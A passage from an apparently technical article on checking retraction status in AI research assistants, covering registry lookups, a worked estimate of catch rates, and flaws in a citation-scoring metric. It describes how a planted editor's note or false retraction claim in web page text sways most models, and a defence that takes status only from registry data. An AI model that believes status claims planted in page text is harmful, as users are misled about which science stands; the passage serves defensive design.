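For the 2024 PDF of the vinegar trial, the procedure would look up the DOI and ignore any text in the file that suggests the paper still stands. On 22 September 2025 it would have found no change, and the answer would have included that date. Once the retraction reached a registry, step 7 would remove the trial's results from the context, and the daily re-check would identify the saved answer. The procedure can't stop the model from repeating the weight loss figure from memory without a citation, because step 10 would have no reference to look up.

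### False status claims on web pages

Anyone can publish a page that falsely describes a sound paper as retracted, and someone with a product to sell could falsely claim that a journal has cleared a retracted trial. Models are likely to treat such claims as true. In the tests by Jiao and colleagues, a single editor's note in the text of a page changed most models' answers, and the models could not verify that the note was genuine.

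Status should therefore come from the registry, not from the text of a page. The program writes the label into a separate field, and the prompt instructs the model to take a paper's status only from that field. Before passing the page text to the model, the program also removes anything in it that imitates the label's format. Nobody seems to have tested how well models follow this instruction when a page contradicts the label, so the check in step 10 should compare the answer with the registry result, not with the page text.

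A page about a retracted study could show the DOI of a sound one, and a lookup would return a clean result for the wrong paper. Comparing titles in step 2 guards against this and also catches accidental mismatches. Samsonau notes that language models often mix details from several papers, so that a reference's DOI leads to one work and its arXiv number to another.

A true retraction announcement, like the one on BMJ Group's press release page, can appear before the registry entry, so the program shouldn't ignore page text completely. A retraction claim in page text should prompt a fresh lookup. If the registries still have no entry, the program can follow the DOI to the publisher's own page. If that page confirms the retraction, the program can report that the publisher has announced it but the registries don't yet list it.

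Registries can also contain false entries, but Crossref's source field makes them easier to trace than false claims on an anonymous web page, whose owner may be impossible to identify.

### Which improvement helps most

A simple estimate shows where effort would pay off. Suppose that registries record 95% of retractions, and that 98% of those records are current when a user asks a question. The system consults the record for half of the retracted papers it retrieves, and the model acts on 90% of the notices it receives. All four rates are invented. If they are independent, the share of cases caught is:

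0.95 × 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.42

The system would miss more than half of the retracted papers it retrieves, even though three of the four steps work at least 90% of the time. The table shows the effect of perfecting one step, or both registry steps, while leaving the others unchanged.

| Improvement | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Registries record every retraction | 44% |
| Every record is current | 43% |
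| Both of the above | 45% |
| The model acts on every notice | 47% |
| The system consults the record every time | 84% |

Perfect registries would add only three percentage points to the share caught, while consulting the record every time would double it. In any such chain, perfecting the weakest step gives the largest gain, because raising a rate *r* to 1 multiplies the result by 1/*r*. Once the system checks every paper, the model's response becomes the weakest step. Perfecting it would raise the share caught from 84% to 93%, while perfecting the registries would raise it to 90%.

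The rates may not be independent. A well-known retraction is more likely to be in the registries, to turn up in a search, and to get a proper response from the model. Suppose half of the retracted papers are well known. For these, the system consults the record 90% of the time and the model acts on every notice it sees. For the obscure half, those rates are 10% and 80%. The averages are still 50% and 90%, but the system now catches about 46% of cases instead of 42%. It catches 84% of the well-known retractions but only 7% of the obscure ones, a difference the overall figure doesn't show.

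If the rates come from separate tests and nobody knows how the failures overlap, the true share could be from 33% to 50%. It can't be more than 50%, because the system checks only half of the papers. It falls to 33% if each failure affects different papers, since the failure rates of 5%, 2%, 50% and 10% then total 67%. To avoid this uncertainty, a developer can measure each rate only among the papers that passed the earlier steps, or count the final answers that handle a retracted paper correctly.

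A lookup at retrieval and a check of the reference list are likely to miss the same retracted papers, such as those without a DOI or a registry entry. If each missed 10% of retracted papers, the two together would probably miss more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

### Scoring systems on how they handle retractions

Developers also need a way to tell whether a check works. *Dead Science Walking* scores a system as 1 minus the share of its supporting citations that are retracted and carry no warning. The score leaves out background references so that a system can't raise it by adding irrelevant ones, but a system can still raise it by citing more relevant papers. One unflagged retracted paper among five supporting citations gives a score of 0.8, and the same paper among fifty gives 0.98, although the reader may be misled just as badly.

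The larger problem is that retractions are rare. The paper estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar would often score about 0.998 even if it ignored retractions, meaning that two in every thousand supporting citations would be unflagged retracted papers. A system that caught half of them would score 0.999, and a perfect one would score 1. All three scores round to 1.00 at two decimal places.

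A system that never checks for retractions could also get a perfect score by chance. If a test has 1,000 supporting citations, each with a 0.2% chance of being an unflagged retracted paper, the probability of getting none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that the high baseline isn't reassuring and that the score is informative mainly on contested or fraud-prone topics.

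A better measure would be how often the system handles a retracted paper correctly when it retrieves one. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions with ten supporting citations per answer, and each retrieves a retracted paper for 20 of the questions. The first never checks and cites the retracted paper without a warning in 16 of those 20 answers. The second checks and cites it without a warning in 2.

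| System | Original score | Share of the 20 cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0.9984 | 20% |
| Checks | 0.9998 | 90% |

Twenty cases are too few for a reliable comparison, so testers would need to choose questions likely to bring up retracted papers. They would also need the system's search logs, which companies rarely share. Outsiders could approximate the measure by asking about topics where a retracted paper is among the most relevant results.

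A system that filters its index would never retrieve a retracted paper, so this measure would have no cases to count. Testers could run the same questions with the filter turned off to see which papers it removed. If the question was about the topic in general, they could count the removal as a success. If the user asked about the retracted paper itself, an answer that doesn't mention the retraction should count as a failure.

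The test also needs retraction notices and sound papers, because a system that rejects everything would otherwise score 100%. For each retracted paper, testers could add a question about a sound paper on a similar topic and count how often the system wrongly warns about the sound paper or leaves it out.
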